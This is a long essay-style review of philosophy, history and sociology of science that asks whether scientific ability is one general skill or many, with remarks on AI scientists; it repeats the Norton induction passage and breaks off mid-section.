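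Wylie turns this into a dilemma. An account of the scientific method general enough to cover every science is likely to be "trivial", while one specific enough to guide somebody's work no longer covers every science. Suppes said only that the shared methods don't go very far towards describing any particular science.

The weak point is the word "trivial", because some completely general rules are easy to state and hard to obey. For example, you shouldn't treat data as a test of a hypothesis if the same data suggested it. Suppose a researcher checks 20 irrelevant factors, each of which has a 5% chance of looking important by luck. The chance that at least one of them looks important is

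$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

if the factors are independent. This is true whether the factors are soil minerals or interest rates, and researchers in many fields have fooled themselves in just this way. But the rule only tells you what not to do. Someone who had mastered it would still be unable to record from a single neuron, and Suppes could fairly say that this was his point.

Suppes's evidence about handbooks is also weaker than it looks. The fact that an expert can't read a handbook doesn't show how hard the expert would find it to learn the material. Suppes said that the experimental literature was impenetrable without "a major learning effort", which his daughter was making, but he didn't say how much smaller that effort would be for somebody who had already mastered another experimental science. A language model has usually been trained on handbooks from every discipline, so unfamiliar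 vocabulary is less of an obstacle to it than it was to Suppes, though it may still be unable to carry out the techniques the handbooks describe.

### Kinds without a single system

Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy works only if the world is naturally sorted into kinds that fit together. In *Disorder*, John Dupré (2025) looks back on a career spent arguing that it isn't. He started from ordinary words for plants. Carpenters in Europe use "cedar" for trees of the genus *Cedrus*, but the American Eastern red cedar is a juniper and the Western red cedar is a cypress. Carpenters group these trees together because their wood resists rot or moths, while botanists separate them by ancestry. Both classifications are based on real properties of the trees.

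Some philosophers replied that carpenters don't matter, since natural kinds are the kinds that science recognises. But biologists don't agree about kinds either. Dupré says they use over two dozen definitions of a species, some based on evolutionary history and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. Suppose two groups of frogs in a valley are nearly identical genetically but never mate with each other, because their calls differ. A biologist who defines a species by interbreeding will count two species, and one who uses genetic distance will count one. Someone deciding which populations to protect may need the first count, while someone tracing where the frogs came from may prefer the second.

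Dupré's earlier essay *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity* gives the general argument. One thing can belong to many overlapping kinds, all equally real. Dupré is a human, a primate, a male and a philosophy professor, and there is no further fact about which of these he *really* is. Scientists could base a sound inquiry on any of many such classifications, so there is no reason to expect their inquiries to converge on a single system. Which inquiries to pursue depends on what we want to know. Dupré calls this position promiscuous realism.

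Robert Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, thought that the argument failed and that biologists might still arrive at an integrated conception of species. Wylie quotes his comparison with astronomy in 1590, when an astronomer could choose between the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe, and a pluralist could have said that each was good for something. A hundred years later, Newton's followers had one theory of the planets, and biology may just be immature, as astronomy was in 1590.

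Dupré (1996), in a reply with the same title, accepted that he couldn't rule out convergence but thought the evidence against it was stronger than Wilson allowed. In *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity*, he concedes more generally that no amount of evidence about how diverse science is now could rule out the possibility that most of it is immature, which is why he also argues from metaphysics. Nearly thirty years after Wilson's objection, Dupré can still count more than two dozen species concepts, and Wylie thinks that methods and theories tend to multiply as sciences mature. This counts against Wilson, but not very heavily, because convergence can take much longer than thirty years, as it did in the 144 years between Copernicus's book and Newton's.

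Tahko's defence of unity, which he calls natural kind monism, doesn't need biologists to agree. He holds that there is only one notion of a natural kind, and that whatever falls under it meets the same general criteria, even though there may be many kinds of thing and many useful ways of grouping living things. He also thinks that the search for unity is central to scientific practice, and points to the physicists who showed that electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force have a common theory. Wylie cites the philosopher Margaret Morrison for a different reading of this case, on which the mathematics is unified but the two forces remain distinct. Even if Tahko is right, the unity he defends concerns only what it takes to be a kind, so understanding it would not help a chemist tell frogs apart.

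### A family of sciences with common virtues

Dupré applies a similar idea to method. Wylie quotes him as saying that science is at best "a family resemblance concept". The phrase comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that chess, football and patience are all games although no interesting feature is common to every game, just as some members of a family share a nose and others a way of walking. On this view, we should ask whether a particular piece of economics has the virtues that make inquiry trustworthy, rather than whether economics follows *the* scientific method.

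Wylie lists the main ones that Dupré proposed:

- sensitivity to empirical facts
- coherence with other things we know
- reliance on plausible background assumptions
- exposure to as wide a variety of criticism as possible

Marc Ereshefsky (1995) discussed this list in *John Dupré, The Disorder of Things*, a review of the book in which Dupré set out these views. According to Wylie, he called the list a "fairly stable core" of nontrivial features that belong to scientific method everywhere. He also noted that Dupré treats other virtues, such as simplicity and generality, as more important in some fields than in others. This is a good objection, because if every respectable science needs the same four virtues, the sciences have more in common than the members of a family do.

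But the four virtues are not a procedure, and Wylie says they don't bring back a single scientific method. Courts and good newspapers need them too. That may be an advantage for the question of general capability, because an investigator can have these virtues, whereas laws and classifications belong to sciences. The virtues are also close to the "good judgement about problems and evidence" that the one ability reading requires. But having them in general may not help much in a particular case. A chemist can be scrupulous about evidence, welcome criticism and still misinterpret a recorder's silence at a pond because she doesn't know when frogs call.

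### Laws that need shelter

Nancy Cartwright argues that scientific laws may apply only in limited circumstances. Physicists can predict very accurately how a steel ball will fall in an evacuated tube. But in an example she borrowed from Neurath, nobody can predict where a banknote dropped in a windy square will land. Cartwright thinks nobody is justified in assuming, as most people would, that the same laws govern both and the banknote is just too complicated. In her view, laws are true of what she calls nomological machines, which are stable arrangements of parts shielded from interference. We build most of them in laboratories, though a few occur naturally, like the solar system, whose parts are few and very far from anything else. Elsewhere, events may not follow laws, and she calls this patchwork of order and disorder a "dappled world".

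Dupré uses her argument against the idea that physics is complete. He says physicists test their laws in highly controlled conditions, and asks why laws that hold for an electron in a cloud chamber should also hold for one inside a living cell. Elsewhere he offers an analogy. We can predict exactly what will happen if we shut a hungry fox in a small enclosure with a rabbit, but nobody concludes from this that precise laws govern the ecology of the Amazon rainforest.

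Defenders of universal laws can point to cases where the laws seem to hold inside living things. In a hospital scanner with a magnetic field of one tesla, the hydrogen nuclei in a patient's liver resonate at about 42.58 million cycles per second, just as they do in a flask of water, apart from shifts of a few parts per million that depend on the surrounding molecules. Cartwright could answer that a scanner is itself an elaborate nomological machine, with a shielded room, a uniform field and a patient told to lie still. That is true, but the scanner doesn't shield the nuclei from the liver's own chemistry. A law that holds in so many unlike settings probably holds in the windy square too, and our lack of detailed knowledge of the wind better explains why we can't predict the banknote's path.

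Her argument still holds as a practical point. Even if the laws are universal, people can use them to make precise predictions only where conditions are simple or under control. The chemist with a flask has that control, but the ecologist at the ponds doesn't, and neither do astronomers, historians and many economists. This is a real difference between ways of doing science, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between disciplines, since some ecologists raise tadpoles in tanks and some chemists study the open atmosphere.

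### Styles of reasoning

Hacking had an account of such differences. He took it from the historian Alistair Crombie, who distinguished six styles of scientific thinking in the European tradition:

- deducing consequences from postulates, as in geometry
- exploring and measuring by experiment
- building hypothetical models by analogy
- ordering things by comparison and classification
- analysing populations with statistics and probability
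- explaining things by their historical development, as in evolutionary biology

Hacking added a laboratory style, in which scientists build apparatus to create phenomena that don't otherwise occur. He was interested in how each style has its own standard of validity. Measuring ten thousand triangles and finding that the angles always add up to about 180 degrees doesn't prove a theorem, and deducing from postulates how fast a drug will leave the blood doesn't test the prediction. A new style also introduces new claims that can be true or false. Before statistical reasoning, nobody could have said that 62% of the frogs in a valley survive the winter, give or take 4%, because there was no way to establish or refute such a claim.

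This disunity is deeper than a difference in equipment. If each style supplies the standards by which we judge it, it may seem that nobody could show that a style was bad. But scientists can check the results of one style against those of another. Evolutionary biologists who use fossils to work out when two species separated can check the date against the differences between the species' genes, and an experimenter can refute a prediction derived from a model. Experiments don't determine what counts as a good derivation, but they can test whether its premises are true of the world.

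The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy built on Hacking's idea. Styles cross disciplines, and they accumulate, because a new one adds to the old ones instead of replacing them. She calls the result foliated pluralism, since each style adds a layer to what scientists know about an object. For example, when scientists study a fungal disease of frogs, taxonomists classify the fungus, geneticists reconstruct where it came from, experimenters infect tadpoles in tanks, field biologists estimate how many adults survive, and modellers calculate how fast the disease will spread from pond to pond. Researchers studying human influenza would use the same five styles.

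If Ruphy is right, we should expect a few shared styles rather than a separate craft for each discipline. Broad competence would then be much easier to acquire, because there may be hundreds of disciplines but only six or seven styles. But Crombie was a historian sorting a very large body of European science, and someone else might have arrived at a different number. The styles are also very broad. "Experiment" includes both colliding protons and asking people to taste yoghurt, and the handbooks that Suppes couldn't read mostly belong to a single style. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ruphy as recommending "metaphysical abstinence", by which she means that pluralists should argue about particular areas of science at particular times and not about the structure of science as a whole.

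### Local facts and the no-free-lunch theorem

John Norton's attack on a universal method is more radical than Hacking's, because it applies to the simplest kind of inference there is. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) he compared two arguments:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

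John Norton compared two arguments of the same form. One infers that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first is good and the second is bad, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concluded that facts like these justify inductions, and that no rule of the form "some A's are B, so all A's are B" does. He argued that all induction is therefore local, since each such fact applies only in a limited domain.

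Critics ask where the facts that license inductions come from. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by testing some and generalising, but that was itself an induction, which needed another fact to license it. Norton accepts that the chain goes on, but doesn't think it has to end in a universal rule. Bayesians reply instead that his facts belong in the prior. A chemist who is nearly certain that an element has just one melting point can generalise from a sample or two of bismuth, but would need many more samples of wax without a similar belief about it. Norton can respond that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. Both sides agree that a learner who doesn't know which things are uniform won't learn much.

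In 1996 David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a theorem that seems to make Norton's point mathematically. This theorem and a version for search problems, which he and William Macready published in 1997, are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose three ponds along a stream are each either infected (1) or clean (0), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. An ecologist tests the first two ponds and has to predict the third. She might use the rule *Repeat*, which predicts that the third pond will be like the second, *Reverse*, which predicts that it will be unlike the second, or *Always clean*.

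| Pattern | Repeat | Reverse | Always clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | right |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | wrong | right | right |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong | right |
| 101 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 110 | wrong | right | right |
| 111 | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Times right** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

No other rule can do better. Whatever the ecologist finds in the first two ponds, exactly two patterns fit her results, and they differ only in the third pond. Any prediction she makes about that pond will be right for one pattern and wrong for the other. The patterns can be paired this way for any number of ponds and any rule, so averaged over all the patterns, every rule does equally well on unseen cases.

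Anything that learns well in some worlds must learn badly in others, but this doesn't make a general scientist mathematically impossible, because the average gives all eight patterns the same weight. If the patterns were equally likely, the third pond would be infected half the time whatever happened in the other two, so nobody could use what they had observed to predict what they hadn't. Nobody could do science in such a world, and ours isn't like that. Suppose instead that the infection drifts downstream, so that each pond has an 80% chance of being in the same state as the one before it, and that the first pond is equally likely to be infected or clean. Then 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.32, 010 and 101 have 0.02 each, and the other four patterns have 0.08 each. *Repeat* would be right 80% of the time, *Always clean* 50% and *Reverse* 20%.

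The theorem does show that any learner that beats chance relies on some assumption about the world, even if unstated. A general learner would need assumptions that hold in many fields, such as that nearby things tend to be alike or that only a few causes matter much at once. These hold fairly widely but not everywhere, and cryptographers design ciphers to violate them. How many such assumptions the sciences share is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

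### From many sciences to many capabilities

Even if Fodor is right that nobody will ever derive the laws of economics from physics, one person can be good at both. Jan Tinbergen took his doctorate under the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, and in 1969 shared the first Nobel prize in economics. Similarly, some people speak both Finnish and Mandarin, though nobody can derive the grammar of one from that of the other.

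To get from the disunity of the sciences to the many skills reading of general capability, we need something like this:

1. The sciences differ in their laws, concepts, methods or standards.
2. Competence in one science gives little help in another.
3. So the ability to do science is really many separate capabilities.

Philosophers of disunity have argued at length for the first premise but have said little about the second, which is the one that matters here. The second premise is an empirical claim about investigators and how they learn, so arguments about the reduction of laws or the number of species concepts cannot establish it.

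Either premise can also hold without the other. Tinbergen's case is a small piece of evidence that competence can carry over between sciences with separate laws. Suppes's physicists, by contrast, all accept the same basic laws but can't read one another's handbooks.

The second premise needs a measure of "little help". One simple measure is the training that somebody saves. If *T* is the time a beginner needs to reach a given standard in ecology, and *T′* is the time the same person would have needed after mastering chemistry, the saving is

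$$\text{saving} = \frac{T - T'}{T}$$

If a beginner needs 2,000 hours to learn to design pond surveys as well as a working ecologist, but would have needed only 1,500 after mastering chemistry, then mastering chemistry cuts the training time by 25%. Nobody can measure both times for the same person, and comparing chemists with other people can mislead, because people who finish a chemistry degree may already have been quick learners. The comparison is easier with an AI model, because researchers can copy it, train only one copy on chemistry, and then train and test both copies on ecology.

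Even if learning one science saved nothing in learning another, that wouldn't quite establish the many-skills reading. Chemistry might teach nothing of use in ecology, but the people or models that learn chemistry fastest might also learn ecology fastest. They would then have one general ability, the ability to learn. So the second premise has to mean both that training doesn't transfer and that being good at one science isn't correlated with being good at another.

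Some of the arguments for disunity suggest when learning one kind of science should make another easier to learn, though Fodor's predicts nothing either way. Suppes's suggests that knowing one field's experimental techniques will help little in learning another's, even when the fields are neighbours. Cartwright's suggests that earlier training will help less when someone moves from work under controlled conditions to work without them. Ruphy's implies that training should carry over more within a style of reasoning than within a discipline. For example, a field biologist who has learned to estimate how many frogs survive, when she never sees some of them again, should find it fairly easy to learn how hospital statisticians estimate the survival of patients who drop out of a study. She may still be unable to tell two species of frog apart by their bones, even though that task belongs to her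 own discipline.

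## Histories and field studies of scientists at work

Suppes could not read his daughter's journal, but he never found out how long it would have taken him to learn. Since the 1970s, historians and sociologists have studied that kind of learning directly by interviewing scientists, observing them in their laboratories and going through the records of past experiments. They mostly describe field-specific skills, though some of their cases include people who carried a skill from one field into another.

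### Copying a laser

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi held that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and Polanyi thought research depends on similar abilities, which he called tacit knowledge. To study how such knowledge spreads, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed laboratories that were trying to build the same high-pressure gas laser, called the TEA laser. He could easily tell who had learned the skill, because the laser either worked or didn't.

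A Canadian defence laboratory built the first TEA laser in 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

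Only some of the reasons for these failures fit Polanyi's idea. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But people who had built a laser often didn't know what made it work. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which everybody had thought insignificant, and said that only his previous experience had let him see it. People were also wrong about what mattered. One design needed electrodes with a particular curve, and its inventors gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins thought that better cooperation would have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. A second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an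 American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

A later case took much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured how long a small cylinder of sapphire goes on vibrating when left alone, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could reproduce their long times. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed this partly to missing know-how, which included finding a support for the crystal that absorbed no energy. He defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" put into words, formulas or diagrams. The difference between "cannot be" and "have not been" matters greatly for a machine that learns mainly by reading. Scientists could still write down knowledge that has only gone unrecorded, and Collins suggested that a small addition to experimental reports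 would help others to repeat the work. The machine would need practice or a teacher to learn what nobody could write down.

Collins acknowledged that his laser builders were untypical of scientists, and probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, because the technique was new and the knowledge went into visible objects. He also reported some evidence against that argument. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had, so earlier experience did save some learning. He didn't say how much. All the learners were already experimental physicists or worked closely with them, so the study doesn't show how a chemist or an ecologist would have done.

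### Particle physicists and molecular biologists

Most of the scientists Collins studied agreed on what counted as a working experiment. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* (1995), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared two sciences that experiment in quite different ways. She observed experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and work in molecular biology.

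A particle-physics experiment takes many years, but physicists only occasionally see the particles they are interested in. Two of the experiments Karin Knorr Cetina describes collected data in four periods of about four months between 1987 and 1990. The particles are also extremely rare, and in the search for the Z particle in the early 1980s, physicists kept fewer than one in every 10 billion interactions. Physicists therefore spend most of their time studying their own detector, for example how often it misses a particle and how often an ordinary event imitates an interesting one. They told Knorr Cetina that a purely experimental measurement means nothing by itself.

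The particle physicists Knorr Cetina studied treated disagreement between theories as a kind of measurement error. In early 1991 there were about 45 competing sets of functions describing how quarks and gluons are distributed inside a proton. The physicists preferred to repeat their calculation with every set and report the spread of the answers as an uncertainty. Knorr Cetina found this stunning, because in sociology or molecular biology people who hold different theories argue with one another.

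Molecular biologists handle their materials every day. When a reaction fails, they usually don't investigate why. They change the procedure in several ways and keep whatever works. Karin Knorr Cetina calls this strategy "blind variation" and compares it to mutation and natural selection. Like the laser builders Harry Collins studied, molecular biologists don't put much trust in written protocols, and would rather travel to a laboratory where a method works.

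These look like two methods, but one rule could recommend both. Suppose that any change to a failed procedure has a probability *p* = 1/5 of fixing it, whatever the researcher has tried before. The average number of attempts needed is

$$\frac{1}{p} = 5$$

A biologist who can make one attempt a day will usually succeed within a week or so, and spending a month finding the cause of a failure would be foolish. A physicist who has to wait for a four-month run to test each change would need 20 months to make five attempts, and should study the detector first. According to Knorr Cetina, molecular biologists give another reason for not looking for the cause. Their tools include the machinery of living cells, which they only partly understand, so their attempts to explain a failure soon reach a limit. Physicists, however, can calculate much of what their detector does.

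So the comparison doesn't refute the one-method reading. However, someone who knew only the rule "do whatever is likely to be quicker" couldn't work in either laboratory, because they wouldn't know which changes were worth trying or what the chances were. Knorr Cetina adds that a field's habits support one another, so biologists couldn't adopt the physicists' approach to error without changing much else. She later expanded the comparison into a book, *Epistemic Cultures* (Knorr Cetina, 1999), whose title refers to the arrangements that determine how the people in a field know what they know.

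Two sciences are a small sample, and her method favours contrast. She viewed each science through the other, which she says lets an observer discern "not the essential features of a field, but differences between fields". Both groups presumably keep records, distrust lucky results and notice when a number is absurd. An observer comparing the two laboratories has little reason to write down these shared habits, although they are the skills that a general scientific ability would include.

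### Pictures and counts

The historian Peter Galison found a similar divide inside particle physics. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999), which outlines his book *Image and Logic* (1997) for a review symposium, sorts the field's instruments into two traditions. Physicists in the image tradition used cloud chambers, nuclear emulsions and bubble chambers, in which a particle leaves a track that can be photographed. Those in the logic tradition used Geiger counters, spark chambers and wire chambers, which register particles electrically.

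Teachers in each tradition taught students its techniques and its idea of a convincing result. Image physicists hoped for what a reviewer in American Scientist calls "golden events", single photographs clear enough to establish a new particle. Logic physicists thought a single event meant nothing, so they collected large numbers of them. In the last quarter of the twentieth century the traditions merged, and physicists now use computers to draw pictures from thousands of electronic signals.

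The philosopher Kent Staley objected in *Golden Events and Statistics* (1999) that both traditions had always used the same statistical argument. If known processes would produce an average of 0.002 photographs resembling a new particle over the whole experiment, one such photograph is very persuasive, because the chance of getting it by accident is only about 0.2%. The chance is also about 0.2% that a set of counters will register at least 130 events by accident when known processes would produce 100 on average. On this view, a golden event is convincing only because physicists know how rarely anything else could have produced it.

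Staley's objection seems right about the arguments, but it does not remove the difference in skills. Someone who could do both calculations would still have to learn how to keep a bubble chamber working, or how to wire a thousand counters together. The traditions shared a standard of justification, as Carnap thought all sciences did, but they trained people to do different things.

Some scientists do cross much wider gaps. Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber and whom Galison places in the image tradition, won the Nobel prize in physics in 1960, then turned to molecular biology and later to neurobiology. He thus moved between the two sciences that Knorr Cetina compared. But neither she nor Galison set out to measure how much earlier skills help in such a move, and Nobel laureates are a poor guide to how most physicists would do. Finding out would require also studying people who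 moved and did badly, as researchers do when they use career data to measure transfer between fields.

### Trading zones and early computer simulation

Even within physics, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate journals and conferences, and they can mean different things by words such as "mass". In *Trading Zone*, Galison uses anthropology to explain how they still manage to work together. Two peoples can agree on how much of one thing to exchange for another, even if they disagree about what the goods mean or why anyone would want them. Trading peoples often develop a simple jargon, which may grow into a pidgin and then into a creole, a full language. Galison calls a place where scientific groups coordinate in this way, without sharing an outlook, a trading zone. He thinks that such disunity makes science more stable, because theories, experiments and instruments usually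 change at different times, so physicists who give up a theory can keep using much of their equipment and many of their techniques.

One of his examples is the radar laboratory at MIT during the Second World War. The physicists there tried to work from the fundamental theory of electromagnetism, but the problems were too complicated. The engineers' techniques, developed for telephones and radio, were useless for microwaves. Slowly and painfully, they learned to describe a device in the physicists' concepts and then combine the pieces by the engineers' rules for designing circuits. By the end of the war, this mixture had become a new field, microwave physics.

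A better test of whether skills transfer between fields is the Monte Carlo method, which Galison, in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, traces to the nuclear-weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis explained it with the card game solitaire. The chance of winning is too hard to calculate, but you can estimate it by playing many games and counting how often you win. The weapons designers similarly needed to know what neutrons would do inside a bomb but couldn't solve the equations. For the hydrogen bomb they couldn't do the experiment either, since it would have required temperatures of about a hundred million degrees. Instead, they could have a computer simulate neutrons one at a time. At each step, a random number determined whether the neutron bounced off a nucleus, was absorbed by it or split it, using probabilities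 that physicists already knew.

The method works badly for rare events. Suppose the computer sends 1,000 neutrons at a concrete shield and 10 get through. The chance error in a count is roughly its square root, so this count is 10 ± 3.2, an error of about 32%. The designers reduced this error with importance sampling. In a simple version, the computer makes neutrons ten times as likely to take the paths that lead through the shield, and counts each one that gets through as a tenth of a neutron. About 100 now get through, with an error of 10, so the weighted answer is 10 ± 1, an error of 10%. Ecologists can use the same technique to count a rare frog by visiting the most promising ponds more often and giving each frog they find there proportionally less weight.

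People in many fields soon took up the method, which Galison says connected activities including weather prediction, industrial chemistry and number theory. The mathematician John von Neumann moved easily between meteorology, reactors and bombs. A chemical engineer and a nuclear physicist could easily talk to each other because their equations needed much the same treatment. They had, Galison writes, "a new cluster of skills in common", but no common laws or subject matter.

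People working on Monte Carlo simulations didn't agree on what they were doing. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought that simulations were closer to nature than differential equations, because nature is itself random. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called the method "a last-ditch resource" in 1954. The work still went on, and by the 1960s Monte Carlo had its own journals and experts.

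In this case, at least one substantial skill carried over between sciences with very different subject matter. This supports the intermediate position that scientific ability consists of a few capabilities, some of which many fields share. But it was only one skill, and Galison says that nuclear physicists and chemists were growing further apart in other ways at the same time. The programs were also often hard to use elsewhere. Only one or two major laboratories could use some of the best ones, and others fell out of use when their authors moved on to different work. Apparently even a computer program, with every step written down, can depend on know-how that its users don't have.

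David Gooding, who reviewed *Image and Logic* for the symposium, asked which cognitive capacities let people work in trading zones. Such capacities, if they exist, might be part of what a general AI scientist would need. In *Author's Response*, Galison (1999) accepted that "we know nothing" about the mental processes involved. His histories show that von Neumann could move between problems, but not whether he relied on mathematics, general intelligence or a skill for talking to people in other fields.

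### Borrowed evidence in archaeology

Archaeologists constantly borrow methods from other sciences, usually without learning to carry them out. In a hypothetical case Wylie describes, two distant prehistoric communities decorated their pots and buildings with similar patterns, and an archaeologist suspects that they traded. Physicists can date the pots by measuring how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed, and chemists can find out whether the materials came from the other community's territory. If both results fit, they strongly support the hypothesis, because the physics and chemistry do not depend on the theory of design that suggested it.

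How strongly the two tests support the hypothesis depends on whether the same mistake could affect both. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of fitting the hypothesis even if the communities never traded. If the errors are independent, the chance that both fit by accident is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the same mistake would affect both tests, the chance may be as high as 10%, in which case the second test adds nothing.

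Wylie distinguishes three kinds of independence that people tend to confuse. Two lines of evidence are causally independent if separate processes produced the traces, inferentially independent if researchers interpret them with separate background assumptions, and disciplinarily independent if they come from separate professions. Having one kind doesn't guarantee the others. For example, physicists and botanists belong to different disciplines, but researchers calibrated radiocarbon dates partly against the rings of long-lived pines. If the altitude at which the pines grew had distorted both the radiocarbon dates and the rings, the rings would have been a poor check, so researchers had to rule this out with other methods, such as dating layers of sediment. Similarly, historians and archaeologists closely defend the boundary between their disciplines, yet both may have accepted the same romantic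 ideas about Native American cultures.

Archaeologists benefit from the disunity of the sciences, because if one theory lay behind every method, a mistake in it could affect all the evidence. A general AI scientist that did the dating, the chemistry and the interpretation itself would carry the same risk, since one wrong assumption might turn up in all three. Its makers would need to make its errors independent, for example by using separately trained systems for each task.

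Judging independence is a good candidate for a general skill because researchers in many sciences have to do it, but it is unusually demanding. Wylie thinks that people have to settle it case by case, by investigating both the physical processes and the history of the disciplines involved. For example, an archaeologist who knew the three definitions perfectly would still have to find out about the pines.

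### Fluency without practice

To use borrowed results sensibly, an archaeologist has to be able to talk to the physicists who produced them. Collins called this ability *interactional expertise*. Someone who has it can discuss a field as fluently as its members do, without being able to do its work. Collins contrasted it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. He had spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, the ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions, but had never done the physics.

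Collins tested the idea on himself, and *Faking versus making*, a blog post on expertise, describes how. Physicists wrote a short list of questions about gravitational waves, and Collins and a physicist each answered them without looking anything up. Other physicists then tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the physicist, and most failed.

Collins's test was small, covering one person after a very long apprenticeship. But if conversation can't distinguish someone who does physics from someone who only talks about it, written questions may not either. A machine could be fluent in many sciences and unable to do research in any of them. The questions Collins answered were about general knowledge, though, and one that required a new calculation or the design of an experiment might have distinguished him from a physicist.

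Language models seem to be the obvious example of interactional expertise, since they learn from enormous amounts of scientists' writing. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledged "startling improvements in language handling", but he doesn't think reading is enough. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and the computing researcher Simon Thorne (2026) returned to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored an unorthodox paper. The physicists had relied mostly on tacit knowledge built up by talking to one another in a closed group. Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge usually starts in conversations like these, which language models "cannot or do not currently access".

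They also argue that the models don't really reason. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching. ChatGPT failed a "dumb" variant in 2023, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne think people had written about the variant in the meantime, or engineers had corrected the models by hand. They then invented a new variant. The models' answers differed starkly from a human panel's, but Collins and Thorne expect the models to catch up in the same way.

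That explanation is hard to refute with puzzles, because its supporters count a failure as evidence that the models can't reason and a later success as evidence that somebody has published the answer. Problems with no written solution would be a better test. If a model finds a correct proof before any person has written one, it can't have copied the answer, though it may have taken other things from human texts.

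Their point about conversation is stronger. A model that has read only the published literature has no record of why the physicists ignored that paper, just as the articles about the TEA laser left out what its builders needed to know. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, studied what happens when a chatbot relies on bad sources. They gave customised versions of ChatGPT selected papers from viXra, an archive known for unorthodox physics, and prepared a list of questions to ask the chatbots. They also told the chatbots how to use the papers, so the experiment may show more about how easily people can misdirect a chatbot than about how well it judges papers on its own.

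In principle, a laboratory could record its meetings and let a model read the transcripts, which might teach the model much of what Collins learned by sitting with the physicists. Like him, the model would have to do this again for the next field, though what it learned from the first might make the second quicker.

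## Experiments and career data on human scientists

Collins, Galison and Knorr Cetina mostly studied people in their own fields, so they could rarely say how the same people would have done in another. Psychologists have tried to find out by giving the same problem to people with different training, and economists by tracking what happens to scientists' papers after the scientists change subject.

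### Searching for a rule

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar developed Simon's idea that discovery is a kind of search. They argued that scientists search two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments, and that each search guides the other. They studied this with BigTrak, a toy vehicle that runs short programs typed on a keypad. Volunteers learned to make it move, turn and fire, and then had to work out what the repeat key did when followed by a number *N*.

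The key made BigTrak repeat the last *N* steps of its program once, but most volunteers first guessed that *N* was the number of repetitions.

| Possible rule | Program: forward. *N* = 1 | Program: forward, left, forward, fire. *N* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole program *N* times | forward | all four steps, twice |
| Repeat the last step *N* times | forward | fire, fire |
| Repeat the last *N* steps once | forward | forward, fire |

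The second program is the better test because BigTrak would do something different under each of the three rules, whereas the first program would produce the same behaviour under all of them. A person can see this only by having several rules in mind. Finding the correct rule can also depend on experiments. In their second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked volunteers to suggest rules before running any experiments. Those who didn't think of the correct rule at that stage found it only by generalising from experimental results.

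An ecologist investigating why frogs are dying also has to search for causes and for studies that would distinguish them, so the two searches may well be part of a general method. But the BigTrak studies leave out most of what philosophers disagree about. The volunteers were all equally new to the key, each experiment was quick, and the toy behaved consistently. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, later added two more spaces, one of ways to represent the data and one of experimental paradigms, or kinds of experiment. These seem like good additions, and they are probably the two spaces where chemistry and ecology differ most.

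### Specialists, other researchers and students

A better test needs people who differ in what they know. For *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) recruited four psychology professors who specialised in memory, six who worked on social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates from Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles, 41 and 36 on average, but the memory specialists had about 20 publications on memory and the others had one or two.

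Participants had to explain the spacing effect, which is that people remember a list of words better if they spread out their study of it. Schunn and Anderson offered two theories. In the first, each study session ties the words to a different setting or mood, which makes it more likely that one of them will match the conditions of the test. In the second, the mind estimates from the gaps between sessions how long it will need the words, and forgets them more slowly if the gaps are long. Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the number of repetitions, the time between them and the type of memory test. The computer then used a mathematical model to produce made-up results, which contradicted the first theory and roughly agreed with the second.

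The undergraduates fell into two groups, according to whether their score on a standard mathematics test was above or below the group's median.

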